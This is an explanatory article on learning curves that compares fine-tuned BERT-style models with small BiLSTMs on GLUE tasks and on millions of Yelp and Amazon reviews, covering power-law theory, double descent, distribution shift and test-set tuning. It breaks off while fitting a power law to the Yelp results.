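# Training-set size, fine-tuned language models and small recurrent models: what learning curves show about generalisation

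## The models, the tasks and the learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's performance on test data against the number of labelled examples in its training set. Labels cost money because a person usually has to mark the right answer for each example, and the curve shows how much accuracy another thousand labels would add. From late 2018, researchers in natural language processing also used learning curves to compare small recurrent neural networks, which learn a text classification task almost from scratch, with large transformer networks, typically BERT or its descendants, which are first trained on billions of words of unlabelled text. The large networks reach a given accuracy with far fewer labels, but whether they also generalise better depends on the test data.

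### The GLUE tasks

Most of these comparisons use tasks from GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets. Three of these datasets appear often in this literature.

SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and the model must call each one positive or negative. "I loved the comedy" is positive.

Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The distinction can be subtle, as in a pair from GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set, which uses the same three labels. If someone has never seen a hummingbird, they have never seen one not flying. The reverse doesn't follow, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird not flying may have seen one in the air.

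CoLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In an easy, invented example, "The girl is reading" is grammatical and "The girl are reading" is not. The real sentences come from books and journal articles on linguistic theory. The score is a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples |
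|---|---|---|
| WNLI | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 634 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 67,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 |
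| QQP | whether two Quora questions are equivalent | 364,000 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 |

The largest training set is about 620 times the size of the smallest. Wang and colleagues included tasks with little training data to favour models that carry knowledge of language from one task to another.

Models improved quickly on GLUE. The best system in the original paper averaged 70.0 across the nine tasks, and BERT scored 80.5 about six months later. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance at 87.1, using the majority vote of five crowd workers who had each practised on 20 examples per task. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, a BERT-based system from Microsoft beat that score within a few months. Human baselines of this type are unreliable,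 as *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues at length about *SuperGLUE* (2019), the harder successor benchmark, but nobody disputes that GLUE became too easy. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, puts its useful life at about two years, and developers now judge leading models mainly on long tasks such as repairing software.

GLUE is still used to evaluate encoders, the BERT-like networks that turn text into vectors for classification and search. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) report averages of 85.2 for the larger BERT, 88.9 for the larger RoBERTa (a 2019 version of BERT trained longer on more data) and 91.0 for their own model of 380 million parameters. These are development-set scores that exclude WNLI, so they are not directly comparable with the 80.5 and 87.1 above.

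Large language models can now do many such tasks from a written instruction alone. In 2023 Zhong, Ding and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (2023), ran ChatGPT on GLUE and compared it with four fine-tuned BERT-style models. ChatGPT won by a wide margin on inference, drew level on sentiment and lost on paraphrase. Later results on other datasets are similarly mixed:

- Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, found that BERT-like models often beat large language models on six difficult datasets, though not where the task needed deep semantics or world knowledge.
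- In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, while fine-tuning kept its edge over most of them on topic and genre, where the labels follow specific guidelines.
- In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the three leading prompted systems came out between zero and about two points behind an encoder fine-tuned on matching data.

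On a learning curve, a prompted model is a point at zero labelled examples, or at least zero supplied for the task. Its performance is now often close to the final performance of a fine-tuned encoder.

### How a BiLSTM and BERT classify a sentence

The usual small model is a BiLSTM, a bidirectional long short-term memory network. *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a plain one. It first looks up each word's embedding, a list of 300 numbers, in a ready-made table. A recurrent network then processes the sentence from left to right. At each word it combines the embedding with its hidden state, a running summary of the words so far, to produce a new hidden state. A second recurrent network does the same from right to left. The two final hidden states are joined end to end to form one vector for the whole sentence.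 Two layers of weights turn this vector into one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For a sentence pair, the same network encodes each sentence separately, and the classifier compares the two vectors.

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label, so nearly everything the network learns about the task comes from the labelled examples. The exception is the embedding table, which Tang and colleagues took from a model trained on Google News. Even the small models were therefore not trained entirely from scratch.

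Their BiLSTM has between 0.96 and 2.2 million parameters, depending on the width of the hidden state. They built it to test distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs. The baseline BiLSTM in the GLUE paper is much larger. It has two layers with 1,500 units in each direction, which works out at roughly 75 million parameters in the recurrent layers alone.

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer published in two sizes. Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and Large has 24 layers and 340 million. They are between 50 and 350 times the size of Tang and colleagues' BiLSTMs. Each layer of a transformer processes all the words in the input together, rather than one by one. It recomputes the vector for each word as a weighted mixture of the vectors for all the words, and the weights, known as attention, depend on the words themselves.

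Devlin and colleagues first pretrained their network on 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and the rest from English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The network had to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. It was also trained to judge whether one passage really followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels, because the answers are already in the text. RoBERTa's developers later dropped the next-sentence task, which turned out to do harm. Pretraining has also come to use much more text. Park and colleagues trained their encoder on two trillion tokens, about the point at which they found that more pretraining stopped improving GLUE scores.

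Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained network to one task. Every input starts with a special marker, and the network's final vector at that position represents the whole input. Devlin and colleagues feed this vector to a single added output layer with one row of weights per label, which means 2,048 new weights for a two-label task on BERT-Large. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts all 340 million parameters, typically in three passes over the data. Both sentences of a pair go in together, so attention connects the words of one directly with the words of the other. Tang and colleagues' BiLSTM has no such connection. Comparing the two models therefore varies pretraining, architecture and size at once.

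### Reading a learning curve

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the standard definition. Let P be the source of the data, a probability distribution over texts and their labels. Draw a training set S of n examples from P, run the training procedure A on it, and write R for the error rate of the resulting model on fresh examples from P. The learning curve is the expected error as a function of n, averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn:

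$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^n}\big[R(A(S))\big]$$

Plots in language processing usually show accuracy, which is one minus this error. Researchers can't average over every possible training set, so they draw several random subsets of each size, train a new model on each, and average the test results. Viering and Loog recommend retuning settings such as the learning rate at every n, because the best values can change considerably with the size of the training set. In many cases they also recommend a logarithmic axis for n, because a linear one can hide small gains.

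Neural network researchers often use "learning curve" for a plot of performance over training time, that is, over repeated passes through a fixed set of examples. Viering and Loog call this a training curve. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish "observation" curves over n from "iteration" curves over time, and warn that the two look alike but mean different things. A network that goes through 1,000 labelled sentences fifty times produces a training curve of fifty points, all from the same 1,000 sentences, whereas a single point at n = 50,000 on a learning curve requires 50,000 different sentences.

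Two learning curves can differ vertically or horizontally. Suppose a pretrained model and a small one score as follows on some task (the numbers are invented):

| Labelled examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, accuracy | 80% | 86% | 90% | 92% |
| Small model, accuracy | 60% | 72% | 80% | 86% |

The accuracy gap is the vertical difference between the learning curves at equal n. It shrinks from 20 points at 100 examples to 6 points at 100,000, so by this measure the small model is catching up. The data ratio is the horizontal difference at equal accuracy. The small model needs 10,000 examples to reach 80% and 100,000 to reach 86%, while the pretrained model needs 100 and 1,000. The ratio is 100 in both cases, so by this measure the small model is not catching up. Sample efficiency is a horizontal comparison, because a model is more sample-efficient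 when it needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given performance.

If the small model's accuracy levels off at 88%, it won't reach 90% with any amount of data, so the data ratio at 90% has no finite value. The ratio is also hard to estimate where the curves are flat. The pretrained model gains only two points between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so a one-point error in its measured accuracy changes the estimated number of examples by a factor of about three. Curves can also cross, with one model ahead on a little data and the other on a lot, and then no single number describes the difference.

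Nangia and Bowman's experiment supplies some real points. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples per task. Set beside the BiLSTM baseline that Wang and colleagues trained on everything, four of the tasks look like this:

| Task | BERT-Large, 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | All data | BiLSTM, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 85.9 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 75.4 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 89.3 | 81.7 |
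| MNLI (accuracy) | 61.8 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 37.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 15.7 |

On SST-2, the BiLSTM trained on 67,000 examples scores lower than BERT trained on 500, so it would need more than 130 times as many examples to match BERT. On MNLI, the BiLSTM's score of 70.3 lies between BERT's scores at 1,000 and 5,000 examples, which puts the ratio between 80 and 390. These figures are rough because there is only one BiLSTM result per task, and Wang and colleagues did not tune its settings for each task. Still, tuning is unlikely to close a gap this large.

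Nangia and Bowman drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same scores, that BERT performs badly when it has few training examples. They compared it with crowd workers, who had practised on 20 examples and scored 97.8 on SST-2 and 92.0 on MNLI. BERT needs fewer examples than a BiLSTM but more than a person.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

The learning curve is defined using training and test examples from the same distribution, P. This is called in-distribution testing. Out-of-distribution testing uses test examples from another source. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might be tested on restaurant reviews, or on sentences written to make it fail.

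GLUE contains a mild version of the second kind. MNLI has a "matched" test set, from the same genres of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one from other genres. The change of genre barely affects scores. BERT-Large scores 86.7 on the matched set and 85.9 on the mismatched one, and the GLUE paper's BiLSTM scores 70.3 and 70.8. GLUE's diagnostic set, which includes the hummingbird example, is much harder. When Wang and colleagues ran their MNLI classifiers on it, the BiLSTM's answers had a correlation of 0.21 with the correct ones and no baseline exceeded 0.28, compared with 0.80 for human annotators.

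In 2019, BERT showed a weakness on a test of argument comprehension outside GLUE, which involves picking the unstated premise that makes an argument work. Quanta Magazine reports that BERT scored 77 out of 100, close to the 80 scored by untrained people. Two researchers at Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University noticed that choosing the premise with the word "not" in it gave the right answer 61% of the time. When they removed such patterns from the data, BERT's score fell to 53, no better than guessing. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about, is called a shortcut. On a learning curve drawn from the original data, BERT's use of the shortcut would have looked like learning.

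A model that needs fewer training examples generalises better to fresh examples from the same source, more or less by definition, because that is what the learning curve measures. Whether it also generalises better to unfamiliar data depends on why pretraining gives it a head start. Billions of words of text may have taught it things about English that no labelled set of a few thousand sentences contains, in which case its lead should survive a change of source. Pretraining may instead make it quick to find whatever predicts the label, including shortcuts, in which case much of the lead should disappear as soon as the shortcuts stop working.

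## What theory says about the shape of a learning curve

Whether a small model eventually catches up with a pretrained one depends on how the two learning curves continue beyond the largest training set anyone has tried. Most predictions start from one formula for the error rate after n labelled examples:

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. A power law with an offset is often among the best.

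The constant c is the asymptotic error, which the curve approaches as n grows without limit. No classifier could avoid some of this error, because labels are ambiguous or wrong. The rest arises when the model cannot represent the best rule. The remaining error, a·n^(−b), shrinks with more data, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks. Halving this remaining error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, which is twice as many if b is 1, four times if b is 0.5, ten times if b is 0.3, and about 20,000 times if b is 0.07.

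### Where power laws come from

The classical explanation is based on the number of parameters. Suppose a model estimates d parameters from n examples. Random variation in the sample gives each estimate a squared error that is, on average, proportional to 1/n. These d squared errors add up, so the model's error exceeds c by an amount proportional to d/n, and b is 1.

Statistical learning theory gives similar formulas without assuming a particular kind of model. With high probability, the excess error is at most about √(d/n), where d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way. So b is 1/2, and quadrupling n halves the limit, just as quadrupling the sample halves the margin of error in an opinion poll. If one of the available rules makes no mistakes, the limit improves to roughly d/n.

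These results are upper limits for the least favourable data distribution, and a real curve can fall much faster. Viering and Loog give the example of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it makes a mistake only when all n training examples belong to the other class, so the error is 2^(−n), which falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

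Measured curves for neural networks usually fall more slowly than the classical rates. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets that roughly doubled in size at each step. They found power laws in all four areas, with b mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Changing the architecture moved the curve up or down but did not change b. Recurrent networks of three different designs all had b close to 0.066 when predicting the next word.

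Each point on most of these curves comes from the best network size for that amount of data. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size fixed, their translation curves were steeper, with a b of 0.30 or 0.36, and levelled off at an asymptotic error. Their speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters, about the size of Tang and colleagues' BiLSTMs, stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. A small network may therefore have a higher c simply because it is small. The formula also fails when there is too little data to learn anything. With fewer than about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, the image classifiers did no better than guessing.

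Viering and Loog are cautious about this evidence because Hestness and colleagues didn't compare the power law with other formulas or measure how well it fitted, and the pattern appeared only after considerable tuning at each training-set size. They call the power law only a good candidate.

One explanation for the slow decline is that language contains many rare cases. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, works with a very simple learner, which handles a kind of situation correctly once it has met one example of it. If kind k turns up with probability p_k, the expected error after n examples is

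$$\sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^n$$

If all the kinds are equally common, the chance that the next example is of an unseen kind falls exponentially with the number of examples. If their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies roughly do, it falls as a power law. When the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), b = β/(1+β), so b is about 0.09 for β = 0.1. The fall is slow because the learner sees the common kinds early, and each further example is less likely to be new. As Novikov acknowledges, the learner can't generalise from one kind to another, and generalising is most of what a language model is for. Still, the idea that b reflects the data more than the network is consistent with what Hestness and colleagues measured. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) develops a related idea and predicts the exponent for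 language models from two measured statistics of the text.

Novikov also shows that quite different mechanisms produce the same curve, so a good power-law fit doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

### Three futures for the accuracy gap

Suppose a pretrained model follows the invented curve 6 + 48·n^(−0.3), in percent. Its error is 18% after 100 examples and approaches 6%. A small model's curve can differ from it in several ways:

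- **Only a is larger, at 96.** The small model starts at 30%. The accuracy gap is 12 points at 100 examples and 0.8 points at a million, so it closes. The data ratio stays at 10 throughout.
- **Only c is larger, at 12.** The gap is 6 points at every n, so it lasts, and the data ratio eventually has no finite value.
- **b is larger, at 0.5, and a is 240.** The small model again starts at 30%, but its curve is steeper. The two cross at about 3,100 examples, and from then on the small model is ahead.

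In the long run the lower c always wins. If the two are equal, the larger b wins.

The learning curves of simpler models often cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler model, tended to do better with little data, and decision trees with a lot. Pretraining reverses this pattern, since BERT is far larger than the recurrent models but its lead over them is greatest when labels are scarce.

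Early measurements may not show how a learning curve will continue. The three small models below all have errors of 30% at 100 examples and 18% at 1,000, but their curves are roughly 12 + 162·n^(−0.48), 6 + 96·n^(−0.30) and 83·n^(−0.22), where n is the number of examples. As n grows, these curves approach errors of 12%, 6% and 0%.

| Labelled examples | Pretrained model | Small model, c = 12 | Small model, c = 6 | Small model, c = 0 |
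|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 300 | 14.6% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| 100,000 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 3.9% |

The gap tends towards 6 points in one case, closes in another, and reverses in the last. With 300 training examples, the three small models are less than one point apart. An error of 23% measured on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so nobody could tell these curves apart using training subsets of up to 1,000 examples.

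This happens with real data too. The power law that best fits Nangia and Bowman's MNLI results with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples has a c of zero. It predicts an error rate of about 9% for BERT-Large trained on the full training set, but the measured rate is 13.3%.

The general reason, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), is that the uncertainty of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the measured range, and that the estimate of c is tied to the estimates of a and b, so an error in one produces compensating errors in the others. Convergence does not show that a fit is reliable. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted 1,648 curves, each to seven training-set sizes, and every fit converged. A fit to any column of the table above would converge too.

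There is some evidence on the other side. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to pretrained models that classify chest X-rays, and found that the slope of the curve at about 50 examples correlated strongly with the level at which it later flattened out. This can help a hospital decide how many scans to label. But all these models were pretrained and did similar work, so the correlation doesn't show how a pretrained model will compare with a small recurrent one that has a different c.

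### How pretraining changes the curve

The simplest account treats pretraining as equivalent to n₀ extra training examples, so the pretrained model's error is c + a(n + n₀)^(−b). If n₀ = 10,000, a model fine-tuned on 100 examples matches one trained from scratch on 10,100, or 101 times as many. At 100,000 fine-tuning examples, matching it from scratch takes only 1.1 times as many, and the accuracy gap has almost gone.

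Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this quantity in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained transformers on 24 billion characters of English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with transformers of the same size trained on Python alone. This removes the differences in size and architecture that complicate any comparison between BERT and a BiLSTM. For a network of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, pretraining helped as much as adding about 1,000 times the Python the network had seen.

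The benefit grew slowly with the amount of fine-tuning data, in proportion to its 0.18th power, so it was not a fixed n₀. The multiplier still shrinks, by a factor of about 6.6 for ten times as much Python. For the smallest networks, with about a million parameters, the curves crossed, and training without pretraining did better beyond about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves the weights in a poor starting position from which a small network can't fully recover, though they didn't check whether better tuning would fix this. They measured code prediction rather than sentence classification, so the numbers don't carry over to GLUE.

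Pretraining can also change a and c. A linear model shows how, because its learning curve has an exact formula. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, consider a number to be predicted, such as a film's rating, that depends on many independent, normally distributed quantities plus some noise. The model uses only p of these quantities, its features, and fits one weight to each by least squares. Write M for the part of the signal that the chosen features miss and σ² for the noise. For n of at least p + 2, the expected squared error is

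$$\text{error}(n) = (M+\sigma^2)\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

When n is much larger than p, this is close to the standard formula with c = M + σ², a = c·p and b = 1. Good features reduce M, which lowers c, and using only a few of them reduces p, which lowers a.

In the invented comparison below, the signal has a total size of 1 and the noise is 0.04. A model that always predicted the average would score 1.04. The ten good features represent the output of a pretrained network, and the lists of 100 represent raw features such as word counts.

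| Labelled examples | 10 features, missing 5% of the signal | 100 features, missing nothing | 100 features, missing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| 120 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

With ten good features, which miss 5% of the signal, 50 examples are nearly enough to reach the asymptotic error of 0.09. With 100 features that miss nothing, the error is much higher at first, falls below that of the ten features at about 170 examples, and ends at 0.04. With 100 features that miss a fifth of the signal, the error stays higher than with the ten. If they missed only 5%, the gap would close. A large lead on small training sets can therefore reverse, persist or disappear as the training set grows, depending on how much of the signal each set of features misses.

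Theoretical work on pretraining finds the same trade-off. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) analyses a classifier that leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a linear layer on its k output values. With n labelled examples, the excess error is at most about √(k/n), plus a constant for the information the representation has lost. The √(k/n) term is small because k is far smaller than the number of weights in the network, but more labelled data does not reduce the constant. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) derives an error that depends on the number of dimensions that pretraining leaves undetermined. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, prove that better pretrained models need fewer labelled examples, in a framework inspired by methods that train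 only a small part of the network or a small addition to it.

Ordinary fine-tuning is different, because it adjusts all 340 million weights of BERT-Large, far more than a BiLSTM has. The argument about a smaller space of rules can apply only if fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. That is plausible, but these theorems don't prove it.

It is also unclear whether pretraining lowers the asymptotic error, c. For a transformer of 2.8 billion parameters, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a formula in which pretraining affects only a, the multiplier of the power law. In that formula, part of the multiplier remains even with unlimited pretraining, and c depends only on the fine-tuning data. That may be reasonable for one large network, but a BiLSTM with two million parameters could still have a higher c than BERT because of its size or architecture.

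### Curves that rise with more data

In the last column of the table above, the error is 0.88 with 50 examples and 2.72 with 90, so the model gets worse with more data. The expected error is infinite for n between 99 and 101, then falls again. This pattern is called double descent over n, or peaking.

The trouble arises when the number of examples is about equal to the number of weights. Only one set of weights then fits every training label exactly, including the noise, and those weights are often very large. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the data, and least squares gives the smallest. With many more examples, the noise averages out.

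"Double descent" became well known from plots of error against model size, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points out that researchers had found the peak in learning curves long before. Viering and Loog date the first example to 1989. A penalty on large weights can remove the peak if its strength is well chosen. The shape of the curve also depends on the error measure. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that in linear regression with normally distributed data, log-loss, which scores the probabilities a model assigns, never gets worse on average with more examples.

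In another pattern, known as dipping, the error falls, then rises and never returns to its lowest point. This can happen when the model cannot represent the right rule and training optimises something other than the error rate, as it does for most classifiers.

Such curves are uncommon but not negligible. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a database of learning curves for 28 learning algorithms on up to 265 datasets. They call a curve non-monotone if the error rises significantly between any two training-set sizes, and non-convex if the gains from more data don't steadily diminish. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, with 25 repeats of each curve, 11.1% of the curves were non-monotone, 10.3% were non-convex, and 14.3% were at least one of these. Dipping occurred in 7.1% of the curves and peaking in 4.4%. Since the statistical test could produce up to 5% false alarms, the overall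 figure for peaking is weak evidence that curves peak in general, though peaks are frequent for particular algorithms.

A few algorithms cause most of the trouble:

| Algorithm | Share of curves non-monotone or non-convex |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) | 27.9% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
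| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Decision tree | 1.5% |

Yan and colleagues also tested whether rescaling the input features would help, since many algorithms work badly when one column runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100,000. It helped only a little overall. Giving every feature the same mean and spread reduced the share from 14.3% to 11.2%, and scaling each to a fixed range reduced it to 13.5%. The first method removed most of the perceptron's problems, though. Nearest centroid, a simple classifier, became worse.

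The odd shapes also matter for forecasting. Yan and colleagues left out the nearly flat curves, which are easy to fit, and fitted power laws to the rest. The typical squared error was more than ten times larger for the non-monotone curves than for the monotone ones.

Their data are mostly tables of numbers and categories, and they ran every algorithm with default settings. They tested neither BiLSTMs nor fine-tuned transformers, so the 14% is not an estimate for text classification. It is still a reason to measure performance at several training-set sizes before assuming that a curve falls smoothly.

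### When training and test data differ

Everything so far assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution P. Under this assumption, more training data brings a model closer to the best rule it can represent for P, and c is that rule's error on P.

When the test data come from a different distribution, Q, than the training data, more training examples may not remove the error. Suppose Novikov's simple learner is tested on a Q with four kinds of sentence, making up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If the training data have the same mixture, the expected error is about 7% after 10 examples and 0.03% after 100. If the training source contains no sentences of the 15% kind, the error on Q can never fall below 15%, although the error on test data from the training source would still fall almost to zero.

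The asymptotic error on Q therefore depends on both distributions and can't be determined from a curve measured on P. Two models can also rank differently on Q than on P, since something learned in pretraining may let one handle the kind of sentence missing from P, while another with the same curve on P can't.

More data is also not guaranteed to help. If a cue predicts the label in P but not in Q, as a shortcut does, more examples from P can make the model rely on it more. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) studies a milder case, in which correctly labelled but unrepresentative examples are added to a representative sample. Even then, the standard proofs no longer show that the added examples do no harm. Viering and Loog cite measured cases of negative transfer, where adding data from one source made a model worse on another.

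## Experiments that train both kinds of model on growing subsets

As training data grows, the accuracy gap between a small recurrent model and a fine-tuned language model could close, persist or reverse. To find out which happens, researchers need to train both kinds of model on increasingly large samples of the same data. The largest GLUE task has 393,000 training examples, and a small model's accuracy may still be rising at that size. Online reviews can provide larger training sets, because customers who write a review also give a star rating, which serves as a label without separate annotation.

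### Star ratings by the million

In *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020) trained models to use a review's text to predict its rating, from one to five stars. They used 6.7 million Yelp reviews and two sets of Amazon reviews, 11.9 million of sports and outdoor goods and 18.6 million of electronics. They set aside a tenth of each collection for testing and trained on between 1% and 90% of the reviews, or roughly 60,000 to 6 million for Yelp.

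The pretrained models were RoBERTa Base and RoBERTa Large. The small models were BiLSTMs with two or four layers, which have 2.4 and 4.8 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. Their embeddings were initialised randomly, so these models learned the task from scratch, unlike Tang and colleagues' BiLSTM, which started with pretrained word embeddings. All the models split text into tokens in the same way, and the researchers tried four learning rates for each.

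| Share of Yelp reviews | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, accuracy | 76.43 | 77.94 | 78.37 | 78.66 | 78.74 | 78.85 |
| Four-layer BiLSTM, accuracy | 67.36 | 73.78 | 75.32 | 75.87 | 76.19 | 76.37 |
| Accuracy gap | 9.07 | 4.16 | 3.05 | 2.79 | 2.55 | 2.48 |

The gap shrinks at every step, and most of the shrinking happens early. The pattern is the same on the Amazon reviews, where the gap falls from 4.9 to 1.3 points on sports and from 4.7 to 1.3 on electronics.

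In Wang, Khabsa and Ma's experiments, the four-layer BiLSTM trained on all the data is still 2.1 points behind the smaller RoBERTa on Yelp and 1.1 points behind it on each Amazon set. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that the final gap between a BERT-style model and a plain LSTM trained from scratch is under 1%. BiLSTMs come within a point of RoBERTa-Large only when they use RoBERTa's pretrained token embeddings, and only on the Amazon reviews.

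The table gives a very different impression when the models are compared at equal accuracy. RoBERTa-Large scores 76.43 after training on 1% of the reviews, and the BiLSTM scores 76.37 after training on 90%, so the BiLSTM needs slightly more than 90 times as much data. By interpolation, the BiLSTM needs about 76% of the data on sports and about 54% on electronics to match RoBERTa-Large's 1% score, or roughly 75 and 55 times as much. RoBERTa-Base has a smaller lead, with a ratio of about 20 on Yelp.

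Wang, Khabsa and Ma point out that a pretrained model with 2 million examples can beat an LSTM trained on 6 million. On Yelp, 60,000 examples would have been enough for the pretrained model to beat that LSTM.

The 2.5-point gap in accuracy and the 90-fold ratio in labels are both correct because the BiLSTM's learning curve is nearly flat by the end. Its accuracy rises by 1.05 points between 2 million and 6 million Yelp reviews. At that rate, gaining another 2.48 points would take 2.4 more triplings of the data, to about 80 million reviews, and the rate is falling.

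The task also limits how large the gap can be. Two customers can write much the same text and one give four stars and the other five, so no model can get every rating right, and the best one here stays below 80%. On the sports reviews, a program that always answered "five" would be right 65% of the time.

Whether the gap or the ratio of 90 matters more depends on what the labels cost. A company with millions of free star ratings may accept the gap in exchange for speed. The two-layer BiLSTM was 21 times as fast as RoBERTa-Base on an ordinary processor and 34 times as fast on a graphics processor. The more accurate four-layer version was only about 11 times as fast on an ordinary processor and 14 times as fast on a graphics processor, well short of the paper's general figure of "at least 20" for LSTMs. A hospital that pays doctors to label records would care much more about the ratio of 90.

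### Stopping on the test set

A network's accuracy on new data can start to fall if training goes on too long, so researchers usually stop when accuracy peaks on a separate validation set. Wang, Khabsa and Ma used the test set to decide when to stop, which is a well-known mistake. Each score is therefore the best of several measurements on the test data, which makes it slightly too high.

Choosing settings by test accuracy inflates the scores by an amount that depends mainly on the size of the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect on three small GLUE tasks, RTE, MRPC and CoLA. They fine-tuned eight pretrained transformers with 30 random combinations of settings each, picked the best combination once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and repeated the procedure 30 times. Picking by test accuracy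 raised the scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points, but the ranking of the models stayed the same on RTE, and only one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two tasks.

Those three tasks have fewer than 10,000 examples each for training, validation and testing together. The Yelp test set has about 670,000 reviews, so the random choice of test reviews shifts a score by only about 0.05 points. Ten passes through the data at four learning rates give 40 candidates to choose from. If all 40 were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the best score would look about 0.1 points better than it really was. The true figure is probably lower because all the candidates are tested on the same reviews. The flaw can't explain a gap of 2.48 points, and both kinds of model benefited from it. Fregonara and colleagues tested no recurrent networks, so their finding about rankings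 gives only indirect support here.

The lack of repeated runs may matter more. Wang, Khabsa and Ma give one score for each model and data size, and don't report how much it would vary if they retrained the network. An error of 0.1 points, though harmless when comparing two models, matters a good deal when extending a nearly flat curve to predict where it ends.

### Where the Yelp curves are heading

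Wang, Khabsa and Ma did not fit a formula to their curves, but their results are detailed enough to try the power law c + a·n^(−b), where n is the training-set size. Under this law, each tripling of n improves accuracy by a fixed fraction of the previous tripling's gain. The subsets triple in size from 10% to 30% to 90%, so the BiLSTM's accuracies at these three sizes are enough to estimate c, the highest accuracy it could reach.

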